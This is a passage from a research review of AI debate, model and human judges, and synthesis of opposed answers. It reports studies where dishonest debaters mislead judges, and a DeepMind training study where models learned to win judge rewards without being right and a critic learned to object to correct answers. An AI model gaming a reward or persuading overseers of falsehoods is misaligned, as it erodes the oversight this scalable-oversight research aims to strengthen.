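If a judge gives one wrong verdict with confidence 0.9 and two right ones with confidences 0.5 and 0.6, its ordinary error rate is 33% but its weighted error rate is 45%. For most of the models, the weighted rate was lowest when answers were limited to between 90 and 120 words. Shorter answers may have left out facts the judge needed, while longer ones gave the persuasive side more room.

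The experiment shows that these judges could be misled, but not how much of the effect came from style. Measuring this would require a comparison in which both answers were neutral or both were emotional. Still, the setup resembles a common situation in which a model searching the web finds a careful article and a passionate one that contradict each other.

Letting the judge check facts seems an obvious remedy, but a few checks can make matters worse. In one experiment, the debaters had page-long descriptions of three invented continents, and the judge had none. An honest and a dishonest debater, both copies of Llama 3.3 70B, argued over questions such as whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a country's economy. The judge could ask another model whether the description supported particular statements. The dishonest debater won this often:

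| Checks allowed | Judge with 70 billion parameters | Judge with 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

Each figure comes from 318 debates, except the row with 20 checks, which comes from only 39. The larger judge's new errors came mostly from bad answers to its checks. In one case, it asked whether the text said that a penalty had been paid "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but not whether anyone had disputed it. The checking model answered "no" instead of "not addressed", which made the honest debater appear to be lying.

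Most of the smaller judge's new errors were of another kind. It checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, found that it was true, and decided that this debater had the better case. A check helps if its result depends on which side is right, as with the tree problem. Both sides accept that the climate changed before there were factories, so confirming it doesn't help the judge choose between them.

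### Debate as a training signal

Irving and colleagues intended debate as a way to train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and those that earn a reward become more likely. If a judge's verdicts supply the reward, the question is whether the model's own answers improve, which is different from whether the judge reaches better verdicts.

Early work measured the judge's accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that training debaters to win with assigned stances raised the judge's accuracy by 4 points. In that experiment, as in the one by Khan and colleagues, the judge saw only the parts of a text that the debaters chose to reveal.

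In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment used a substitute for training that needs less computation. They had a model write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then calculated what would happen if each side increasingly chose whatever the judge favoured. On programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's approval alone lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed this, but selecting the most effective critiques gave no significant further gain. The main results covered only 28 problems, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

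Google DeepMind ran the full training in August 2026. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition maths, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The model alternated between solving a problem as Alice and criticising Alice's solution as Bob. The judge then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the rest. If six of the eight votes favoured Alice, she would receive 0.75 and Bob 0.25.

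They compared this with training in which the judge saw only Alice's solution, and with training that used the answer key directly. These were the highest accuracies on new problems:

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge who sees only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge who also sees a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge's reward and the answer key. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak later in training with a critic, but declined without one. This stability matters more than the 2-point difference suggests, because developers would not know when to stop training on a task without an answer key. Models in training tend to learn to get high rewards from a judge without being right. The critic slowed this down, but it also needed limits, including a cap on the length of its critiques.

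Letting Alice reply to Bob did not help when the judge was the ordinary one. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length, the reply helped the judge and improved Alice's final accuracy. The experiments in which rebuttals added nothing may therefore not apply to judges that rely more on the debaters.

Bob's behaviour also shows that rewards, as well as instructions, can assign a stance. In one version, his prompt told him to confirm correct solutions and criticise only real flaws, and early in training he often conceded. But his reward was higher whenever the judge voted against Alice, even if her answer was right, so by the end he rarely conceded. Alice still improved, which shows that forced opposition can be useful in training, but by then the judge could learn almost nothing from the fact that Bob objected.

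In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train Bob in two other ways. Bob learned to classify solutions well when rewarded for classifying them correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. A critic can identify the right answer and still fail to convince a weaker judge, as happened in the 2024 logic puzzles when debaters pointed out a flaw and lost.

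## Experiments in which people judge two opposed answers

Irving and colleagues designed debate for human judges, who have opinions and limited patience and often know less than the debaters. In the first experiments with human judges, people also wrote the arguments.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to answer questions about stories of around 5,000 words, too long to read in that time. Sometimes the workers also saw short passages that hired writers had picked to support a right answer and a wrong one, and sometimes they saw both the passages and the writers' arguments. The passages made the workers more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further.

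The two arguments did not respond to each other, which might explain the failure. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added counter-arguments and allowed more time. Judges were right 72% of the time with the arguments and 75% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Judges could also decline to answer, which is close to declaring a draw. When the rewards strongly favoured abstaining over guessing, they abstained in 22% of cases after reading both sides and in 20% without the arguments. Reading both sides therefore had little effect on accuracy or abstention.

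Debate did better when the judge could not see the story at all. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited most of their debaters from New York University's debate team and let them quote short passages to the judge, who could ask questions and decide when to stop. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. In about half of the wrong verdicts after consultancies, the judge had failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal the key passage, which an opponent could have quoted.

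When GPT-4 argued instead of people, debate lost this advantage, and judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. One reason is that GPT-4 was unconvincing when it defended wrong answers. Judges who consulted it were right 87% of the time in those cases, but only 74% when it defended the right answer.

Since the stories were fiction, the judges had almost no opinions about them beforehand. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show how debate affects people who already hold strong views.

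### Disputed claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues surveyed 650 Americans and selected 34 with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. The participants judged 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. One false claim was that hydroxychloroquine consistently helps hospital patients, and one true claim was that home-made cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks.

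Each participant first called a claim true or false and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. They then spent three rounds questioning either two copies of GPT-4o that argued opposite sides or a single copy that argued a side chosen at random. Afterwards they judged the claim again. The models could cite web pages, including pages of misinformation, but the judges had to rely on what the models told them. Across 448 sessions of each kind, accuracy changed as follows:

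| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

The paper's abstract reports that debate improved accuracy by 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptical ones. These figures compare accuracy after debate with accuracy after consultancy. Compared with their first verdicts, both groups gained about 7 points from debate. The 4.7-point difference between debate and consultancy could be due to chance (p = 0.2).

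Sceptical judges learned as much from the debates as mainstream judges did, and the two groups differed mainly in how they responded to a single consultant. The published counts imply that mainstream judges finally agreed with the consultant in 78% of sessions and sceptical judges in 67%. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct first answer, mainstream judges gave it up about 60% of the time and sceptical judges 39%. Perhaps people who trust official health advice also find it easier to trust a fluent adviser who cites sources, but Rahman and colleagues did not test this.

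The judges had to choose "true" or "false", so their confidence is a better sign than their verdicts of whether hearing both sides left them in doubt. If confidence in a wrong answer counts as negative, average confidence rose by about 15 points in both groups after a debate. The Brier score (lower is better) improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after a debate but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after a consultancy. On average, the debates moved people towards the truth rather than indecision, although 30% of the final verdicts were still wrong.

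The study is a weaker test of public disputes than it appears. Mainstream and sceptical judges were almost equally accurate at the start, so their general views about the pandemic can't have had much influence on how many claims they got right. Many of the claims were technical, and someone can distrust vaccines without having an opinion on, for example, whether men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure.

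Practice and selection may account for some of debate's 10-point lead over consultancy. The debates took place after the consultancies, and Rahman and colleagues chose 51 of the original 68 people for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Practice and selection are less of a problem for the 7-point gain, which compares the same people before and after a debate, though thoughtful people may gain more than others would.

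The same study tested GPT-4o as a judge, with and without a persona that copied a participant's age, politics, religion and COVID-19 beliefs. With a persona, it judged correctly after 78.5% of debates if the debaters also knew the persona and 77.3% if they didn't. Without one, it judged correctly after 69.8%, about the same as people. Rahman and colleagues suggest that persona-based judges could help supervise advanced AI.

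After consultancies, the personas raised the model's agreement with the verdicts of the people it imitated from 52% to 65%. They did not raise agreement after debates, where it was 66% with personas and 68% without them. Two judges who were right 78% and 70% of the time would agree on about 61% of claims even if their verdicts were unrelated. It is unclear why the personas raised accuracy.

The study tested its 184 climate claims only with model judges, so it provides no evidence about how people respond to a debate over the causes of global warming.

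### Debates about unfamiliar technology

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published a study of people with weaker beliefs. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological developments that many people know little about, including supersonic aircraft, printed human organs and controlled nuclear fusion. For each topic they wrote a true and a false general statement, then ten pairs of more specific ones.

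One pair of statements concerned American policy in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The false one was that the country paid for exploratory research and then gave up because such flights were not viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three turns of up to 100 words each. The honest debater pointed out that Concorde carried passengers from 1976. Its opponent, writing at the same time, argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

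The study had 507 participants in five experiments, but the main result comes from 92 of them. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = .028). Another 80 participants questioned a single consultant. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73.

The 16-point gain probably overstates the usual effect. The debate group happened to start below the 50% expected from guessing, which left it more room to improve. The two groups' final scores also differ by only 9 points. Two other groups read the same kind of debate before a discussion, and across all three groups accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%.

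Counting the people who changed their minds is fairer because it separates those who started out right from those who started out wrong. The percentages below follow from the published figures. The COVID-19 rows include only mainstream judges.

| Study and format | Wrong at first, then right | Right at first, then wrong |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, debate | 43% | 13% |
| COVID-19, consultancy | 42% | 36% |
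| Technology, debate | 35% | 11% |
| Technology, consultancy | 41% | 44% |

In both studies, consultants corrected about as many mistaken judges as debates did. Debate did better because consultants talked judges out of correct answers three to four times as often. That makes sense if an opponent helps mainly by giving the judge a reason to doubt a persuasive falsehood. Debate's lead would therefore be smaller if consultants were wrong less than half the time.

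People who started with the false general belief benefited most from the debates but still did badly. In the main debate group, their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, which left them split almost evenly on questions with a known answer. Their average confidence also rose, from 61 to 70. Koehler's readers saw less agreement among experts after reading opposed comments, whereas most of the people in this debate group became more sure of one answer or the other.

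Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate changes beliefs beyond the statement it covers. After reading one debate, 89 people answered a question on a different part of the same topic, and 58.4% got it right. They present this as a sign that the benefit carries over, but a group of that size could score as well by guessing. A broader limitation is that the researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have specialists verify them.

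### Combining several readers

Across the debate and discussion groups, 61% of readers gave the right answer, compared with 75% of those whose confidence afterwards was at least 85. This suggests weighting votes by confidence. One person who chose the true statement with a confidence of 90 would then outvote two who chose the false one with confidences of 30 and 40.

Carro and colleagues sorted readers of the same debate into 72 groups of three and calculated how each group would have voted. A majority vote was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest post-debate accuracy for people in the study.

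Most of that gain comes from the debate, because individual readers were right 61% of the time after it. By Condorcet's theorem, three independent readers with that accuracy would produce a correct majority about 67% of the time. The actual majorities were right slightly less often, possibly because all three members had read the same arguments, though 72 groups are too few to be sure.

Discussion didn't clearly improve accuracy. When small groups of people talked in a chat room for up to ten minutes after the debate, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71. Among people who talked with two models assigned to opposite sides, accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change that could be due to chance.

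### The same debates with models as judges

Carro and colleagues also had models judge the technology debates. These are the results for judges with no beliefs written into their instructions:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
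| Gemma 3 4B (a small open model) | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. The loss for Claude Sonnet 4 was close to significant (p = .068), and its loss after a consultancy was slightly larger, from 84.4% to 76.6%.

The paper's title contrasts people, who correct their judgments through debate, with weaker AI models, which do not. But the commercial models started with far more knowledge than the people did, and all of them were still more accurate than the people after the debate. Many readers had presumably never thought about American policy on supersonic flight, so the date of Concorde's first commercial service was useful to them. A model that already knows the date gains nothing when a debater mentions it, and the opposing argument may mislead it. In the study by Khan and colleagues, where the judge could not see the story,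 model judges gained a great deal from debate. Small models like Gemma have a different problem, since they may know the fact but be unable to tell which argument is better.

Five commercial models answered 85% to 93% of the questions correctly before reading any arguments, while people who read a debate reached about 59%. A reader who asked one of those models would probably have done better than one who read two of them arguing assigned sides. When models are assigned sides on a settled factual question, the reader doesn't see the model's own answer, which is often the best evidence they could get. Asking a model directly doesn't solve the problem debate was meant for, however, which is how to check a model that may be deceiving its users.

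To test whether debate could correct mistaken models, Carro and colleagues instructed some judges to hold the false general belief. Debate raised these judges' accuracy from 4% to 20% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but lowered it from 17% to 6% with GPT-5.2 and from 13% to 8% with Claude Sonnet 4. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers told each judge both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that stayed wrong may only have been following the first instruction.

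The same difficulty affects the experiments with panels. Each panel had three or seven judges, some instructed to hold the true belief and some the false one, who discussed the debate after reading it. The table shows how often judges in the minority changed their answer during the discussion:

| Panel | Correct minority judges who gave way | Wrong minority judges who gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.8% | 17.7% |
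| Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

When all the judges were copies of one model, those who were right gave way more often than those who were wrong, even though the right judges had been more confident in the panels of three. Forcing three copies to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. In mixed panels, minorities gave way more often when they were wrong, and discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven from 58% to 64%.

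This is some evidence for using different models on a panel, as theorists had suggested for juries, but the difference between mixed and uniform panels was clear only with seven judges. The mixed panels also gave each judge a different demographic persona, so the improvement may not come from the models alone.

### Rhetorical style

A debate that contains the right facts can still mislead a judge who responds to how a debater presents them. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 369 people each read one debate about a detective story with a known culprit. One debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical style, such as heavy jargon or extra length, that exploits a known bias in human judgment.

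Verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the debater who used one of the four styles, whether that debater was right or wrong. If readers would otherwise have been evenly split, about 59% would side with that debater. The four styles had effects of similar size, but none was statistically significant on its own.

The experiment used only texts that had swayed at least one model judge, so the styles may matter less in ordinary writing. But training debaters to win would also select for whatever sways the judge. Recognising the tactic may offer some protection. The 88 people who correctly identified which side had used it chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other participants.

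Readers were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. That difference is larger than the effect of style but less certain, because there were only four stories, and the truthful side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two. The stories in which it spoke first may have been easier to solve.

Many participants also explained their verdicts. Those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on other things, such as motive or opportunity. Better judges may be more likely to look at physical evidence, so this doesn't prove that telling people to do so would help. The result fits the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues, in which readers benefited from passages of the story but not from the arguments built on them.

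## Experiments in which a model writes one answer out of two

Unlike a judge who must choose "true" or "false", a model that writes a new answer from two opposed ones can take a middle position, because one almost always exists. The new answer might combine the correct parts of two flawed answers, which no verdict can do, but it might also mix errors from a wrong answer into a correct one.

### Thesis, antithesis and synthesis

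One common design borrows its terms from German philosophy. A model writes an answer (the thesis), then an opposing answer (the antithesis), and finally an answer meant to resolve the conflict (the synthesis). Abbasloo (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Reasoning Beyond Correctness and CoT*, tested 21 models in this way on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and MMLU, a set of four-option questions on 57 subjects. The procedure has three steps:

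1. The model answers the question and explains its reasoning.
2. A second copy of the model reads the question and the answer, criticises the reasoning and proposes a better answer. Its instructions are to attack the first answer even if it seems correct: "you should challenge it no matter what!"
3. The first copy reads this criticism, which the prompt introduces as help from another agent observing its answers. It then has to "update your answer".

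The first copy never learns that the critic had to object, so it may take the objection itself as evidence of a mistake.

All 21 models became less accurate on both tests. These are the results for eight of them:

| Model | GSM8K, first answer | GSM8K, synthesis | Right first answers abandoned on GSM8K | MMLU, first answer | MMLU, synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O3 | 97.1% | 93.6% | 4–7% | 92.2% | 90.3% |
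| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.2% | 89.5% | 7–11% | 85.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 94.8% | 84.4% | 11–16% | 85.8% | 62.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.9% | 84.2% | 12–16% | 86.5% | 68.6% |
| O1 | 96.5% | 82.7% | 14–18% | 91.1% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5 | 96.8% | 82.0% | 15–19% | 92.2% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5-chat | 96.4% | 56.2% | 42–45% | 88.2% | 50.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.4% | 40.2% | 47–78% | 67.7% | 35.2% |

The ranges in the middle column follow from the accuracies. GPT-5-chat's accuracy fell from 96.4% to 56.2%, so it must have abandoned a right answer on at least 40.2% of the questions. It can't have done so on more than 43.8%, the share it finally got wrong. Dividing both figures by 96.4% gives the range for the share of its right answers that it abandoned.

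Part of the problem is that good models have little room to improve. Even if O3 had corrected all its wrong first answers on GSM8K, giving up more than 3% of its right ones would have lowered its accuracy. But that doesn't explain why GPT-3.5, which had plenty of room to improve on MMLU, fell to 35.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

A small loss can also mean that the critic rarely disagreed. GPT-5-nano's critic usually failed to follow its instructions and gave a different answer on only 15.5% of the GSM8K questions, yet the model's accuracy fell by 10.4 points. If the model changed its answer only when the critic proposed another, it gave up a right answer on at least two-thirds of those questions, though they may have been the ones it was least sure of. O3's critic gave a different answer on 95.5% of questions, but O3's accuracy fell by only 3.5 points.

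Abbasloo concludes that high scores on ordinary tests can hide fragile reasoning. Some of the lost accuracy may come from obedience rather than fragile reasoning, since the prompt presents the criticism as help and asks for an update. Still, O3 and GPT-5-chat had the same prompt and started with nearly the same accuracy, so the test measures a real difference in how models handle a bad objection.

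Models sometimes made the opposite mistake and kept a wrong answer after the critic had found the right one, as GPT-5 did on one physics question. On GSM8K, GPT-5 scored 5 to 14 points higher when a different model wrote the criticism than when its own copy did. Even with the best of these critics, it scored slightly below the 96.8% it had reached before any criticism.

### Critics who look for a real fault

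The instructions to the critic and the final writer probably matter a great deal. Abdali, Solodko and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflecting Large Language Models*, ask the critic to imagine being someone who has "noticed a problem with or defect in a proposed view" and to offer an opposed view that corrects it. In the final step for maths problems, the model lists where the two solutions agree and the defects of each, then writes a third solution that fixes those defects. The cycle can run up to three times.

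With these prompts, synthesis usually helped. On GSM-Symbolic, which varies the details of school maths problems, GPT-4o scored 88.4% with synthesis, compared with 85.2% for the best of the other prompting methods. GPT-4o-mini scored 77.0% compared with 70.9%. On GSM-hard, a harder test of the same kind, Qwen3-8B scored 65.8% compared with 58.5%, but GPT-4o did slightly worse with synthesis than with ordinary self-criticism. The comparison slightly favours synthesis, because Abdali and colleagues report the better of two temperature settings for each test.

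Both studies tested GPT-4o on GSM8K. Its final accuracy was 84.2% after the forced attack and 95.5% with the prompts to look for defects. The studies differ in other ways, including the number of rounds, so the instructions may not account for the whole gap. The 95.5% is also no higher than the 95.9% GPT-4o scored with its first answers in Abbasloo's test. On these easy problems, the better prompts seem to have avoided the drop in accuracy without producing a gain.

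In *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (Candussio, 2026), the critic can agree with the first answer. It checks whether that answer is right and explains why. In the last step, the model reads the question, the possible answers, the relevant documents and both earlier opinions. It does not have to compromise, and it can choose an answer that neither opinion supported.

Answering the questions, such as whether *Arthur's Magazine* or *First for Women* started first, requires combining facts from several passages. If the critic wrongly rejects *Arthur's Magazine*, the model can still find the dates 1844 and 1989 in the documents. Candussio reports that this procedure was more accurate than direct answers and chain-of-thought prompting. Like the free critics in debates, this critic can agree with the answer, so its objections are some evidence of a mistake.

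### Merging many sampled solutions

Opposed answers can also come from one model's repeated attempts at a problem. In *Compute as Teacher* (2026, first released in 2025), Jayalath, Goel and colleagues had a model write eight solutions and then merge them into one. They told it to "reconcile differences", to avoid discarding contradictory insights and, for maths, to finish with a single answer. When merging, the model saw the eight solutions but not the original question. Including the question made almost no difference in a preliminary test.

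They tested three small models on 500 competition maths problems and on health conversations, which a model graded using criteria written by physicians:

| Model | Maths, one solution | Maths, majority vote | Maths, merged | Health, one answer | Health, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 70% | 74% | 75% | 36% | 42% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 79% | 81% | 86% | 39% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 53% | 53% | 29% | 35% |

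In maths, only Qwen clearly did better by merging than by voting. Its merged answer differed from the majority answer on 4.8% of problems and was right in 86% of those cases. Gemma's figures were 7.4% and 82%, which would imply a lead of at least 4.7 points over the vote. But its accuracies in the table differ by only one point, so the benefit for Gemma is uncertain.

The merged answer was sometimes right when all eight solutions were wrong. This happened on about 1% of the maths problems, or roughly five out of 500. One of them defines F(z) = (z + i)/(z − i), starts from z₀ = 1/137 + i, and asks for the result of applying F 2,002 times. Applying F three times returns the starting number, and 2,002 is one more than a multiple of three, so a single application gives the answer:

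z₁ = (1/137 + 2i) ÷ (1/137) = 1 + 274i

One of Gemma's solutions made a mistake in this division and got (1 + 274i)/137. Another got 1/137 + 274i. The other six were wrong too, but the merged solution identified the errors and reached 1 + 274i. A vote could not have produced the right answer, because none of the eight solutions had it.

Recovery of this kind depends on the solutions failing in different places, so that a correct step in one can expose a mistake in another. It would be much harder in cases like the synchrocyclotron problem, where all four models made the same assumption. The merging model also needs several solutions to compare. When Jayalath and colleagues gave Qwen only one, its accuracy rose only from 79% to 80%, so a second try alone does not explain the benefit.

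The instruction to reconcile did little harm here, probably because a maths problem leaves little room for compromise. If one solution ends in 8 and another in 9, a model is unlikely to propose 8.5, and it can look for the faulty step. The merged solutions contained more phrases such as "let's verify" than the originals, which suggests that the models did some checking. In health advice, much of the gain may come from combining points that each answer had left out. If one answer recommends seeing a doctor and another lists warning signs, a merged answer can include both without resolving any conflict.

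The method is mainly meant for training. The merged answer serves as the answer key, and the model is rewarded for solutions that match it. This raised Llama's accuracy on the maths problems from 42% to 56% without using the correct answers. Progress stopped once the model's solutions were so similar that little was left to reconcile.

### Answers drawn from conflicting documents

A chatbot that searches the web has to combine texts that may contradict each other. In *Polistemics*, Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) tested how models handle this when someone asks where a political party stands. They took 485 explanations of 15 parties' positions from voter guides for the 2025 German and Dutch elections. A model rewrote each one as a paragraph that begins by stating whether the party supports the measure.

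GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash then answered questions such as whether the CDU/CSU, Germany's main centre-right group, wants to keep supporting Ukraine militarily. The researchers varied the documents that the models received. These are the average scores for Germany:

| Documents | Score |
|---|---|
| One clear passage | 97% |
| The clear passage among four similar but irrelevant ones | 96–98% |
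| A passage with an ideologically distant party's opposite position, under this party's name | 96–98% |
| No passage | 86% |
| A passage rewritten to hide the party's position | 85% |
| Two passages that give the party opposite positions | 80% |

For the contradictory condition, Peters and colleagues took the second passage from the most similar party that held the opposite view and attributed it to the first party. This made the contradiction plausible. A good response would describe both passages and point out that they conflict.

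Three other models judged each response by majority vote on yes-or-no questions. One question was about false synthesis, which means averaging two opposing stances into a compromise instead of reporting the contradiction. If the CDU/CSU supports sending weapons to Ukraine in one passage and opposes it in the other, a false synthesis might be "The CDU/CSU supports limited deliveries under strict conditions", a position that no party in the documents holds.

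The 80% score is the average of three scores: faithfulness to the documents, impartiality, and whether the model's confidence matched the evidence. It therefore does not mean that 20% of the responses contained a false synthesis. Impartiality averaged 98% across the benchmark. If it was about as high here, the other two scores must have averaged around 71%. The most common failures were not saying that the documents conflicted and not representing their content accurately.

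The models failed in different ways. With the German documents, GPT and Qwen often presented the first passage's position as the party's and ignored the contradiction. Claude mentioned both positions but did not fully cover either. For two newer parties, Germany's BSW and the Dutch BBB, the models tended to produce a false synthesis, merging the passages into a single position.

Peters and colleagues suggest that the models knew too little about these parties to notice the conflict. Someone who knows a party well will see that one of the passages must be wrong, but someone who has barely heard of it may assume that its policy is complicated. This explanation is untested because they compared real and hidden party names only for clear and vague passages. The BSW results also rest on at most 17 political statements, compared with 38 for other German parties.

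Prior knowledge, rather than the order of the passages, may also explain why GPT and Qwen preferred the first passage, which tended to match the party's real position. The preference did not appear in the Dutch data. According to Peters and colleagues, *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) found that a model's tendency to favour its own beliefs over a document depends on how strong those beliefs are and how far the document departs from them.

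The passages had no authors or dates, so the experiment does not show whether models give more weight to better sources. This limits how far its results apply to web searches. If a party's current manifesto and a rival's leaflet disagree about the party's position, a model should usually trust the manifesto, and calling the two equally credible would be false balance. In this benchmark, the right response was to report an unresolved conflict, because nothing in the documents could resolve it.

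When given no passage, GPT always declined to answer. Claude and Qwen usually flagged the missing evidence but often answered from memory anyway. Those answers matched the party's real position 93% of the time for Claude and 79% for Qwen. Across all conditions, Claude scored 91.8%, GPT 91.3% and Qwen 86.6%. The Dutch results had the same ranking and somewhat higher scores.

Even when the models reported a position correctly, they often softened its language. In the German data, they did this most to the far-right AfD, though less when the researchers hid the party names. Softening also moves an answer towards the middle, because a reader may learn which side a party is on but not how strongly it holds its view. The evidence for softening is weaker than for the other results, because the three judges agreed unanimously about it in only 76% of cases. No human checked any of the scores.

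### Why a synthesis has to test the claims

False balance is easier to see in open-ended writing than in tests with short, definite answers. Abdali and colleagues also used their method to develop ideas, asking for a third view that unifies the first two. One run started from the Keynesian policy of raising government spending and cutting taxes in a recession, then doing the reverse in a boom. After four rounds, this had become the view that government intervention can help but "must be balanced with" its long-term effects, efficiency and several other considerations.

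The original policy may be wrong, but a government could act on it in a recession, whereas the final version is compatible with almost any budget. A panel of models still voted the final version valid, because it was asked to check whether the synthesis had followed the instructions for unifying the views, not whether it was true. The formal definition behind the method also requires a synthesis to contain something that goes beyond each of the two views, which, strictly applied, rules out the conclusion that the first view was right as it stood.

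The same instruction produces false balance on the climate question. Suppose the thesis is that human activity is the main cause of warming since 1950, and the critic replies with true points about earlier climate change and the sun. A model told to preserve each side's insights and unify them might write, "Recent warming reflects a complex interplay of human and natural factors, and both deserve serious weight."

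This sentence follows the instruction well. It keeps something from each side and sounds reasonable, but it drops the one conclusion the evidence strongly supports. The mistake is treating the critic's true points as support for the critic's conclusion.

To avoid this, the model needs to test each claim before it writes. It has to ask whether the claim is true and also whether the claim helps to decide between the two answers:

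| Claim | Is it true? | Does it help to decide? |
|---|---|---|
| The climate changed before there were factories | Yes | No, since both sides would expect this |
| Changes in the sun can affect the climate | Yes | Only if the sun's output rose during the recent warming, and satellites show no such rise since the late 1970s |
| The upper atmosphere has cooled while the lower atmosphere has warmed | Yes | Yes, since greenhouse gases produce this pattern and a brighter sun would not |

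The model can then write that natural factors affect the climate but cannot explain the recent warming, most of which comes from human activity. This synthesis still uses the critic's true points and answers readers who wondered about the sun.

A model that tests the claims can still give a middle answer where the evidence supports one. Compromise can also be a reasonable aim, for example when a model drafts a statement that a divided group could endorse. On a factual question, though, the model should be free to conclude that one of the two answers was right. An instruction such as "test the claims, then keep, correct or reject each answer" allows that conclusion, whereas "reconcile the two views" discourages it before the model has looked at any evidence.

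## Experiments on questions without an agreed answer

Questions such as whether voting should be compulsory have no agreed answer, so researchers can't measure whether combining opposed answers improves accuracy. They can still measure whether the combined answer falls between the two sides, sides with one of them, or matches the judge's existing view. The outcome depends heavily on the task.

### Neutral answers and firm verdicts

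Radharapu and colleagues tested models on the same contested questions in three roles, as answerer, judge and debater. Their ten datasets contain about 900 questions, each with two possible answers. The questions cover public controversies, moral dilemmas, etiquette, matters of taste, unsolved scientific questions, personal disputes from Reddit, puzzles about who caused an accident, and short stories with two possible explanations. The five models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact rates are out of date.

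The researchers measured neutrality as the share of questions on which a model took no side. What counted as taking no side depended on the task:

- When answering a question itself, the model said "both", "neutral" or "debatable".
- When scoring two opposed essays one at a time, it gave them the same mark out of ten.
- When comparing the two essays side by side, it declared a tie.
- When judging a three-round debate, it also declared a tie.

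These are simple averages of the rates for the ten datasets:

| Model | Answering | Scoring essays singly | Comparing two essays | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 61% | 61% | 6% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 33% | 11% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61% | 38% | under 1% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 29% | under 1% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 33% | 13% | 38% |

The contrast is greatest on questions about public controversies from the website ProCon.org. The models answered at least 90% of these questions neutrally, but declared a tie at most 18% of the time when comparing two essays on them.

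Part of the neutrality in the first column comes from offering GPT-4o a neutral option. When Radharapu and colleagues asked it the questions from nine of the datasets without mentioning that option, its neutral answers fell from 71% to 38% on average, and from 85% to 31% on questions where web pages conflict. The neutral option can't explain why judges took sides so often, because they could also declare a tie.

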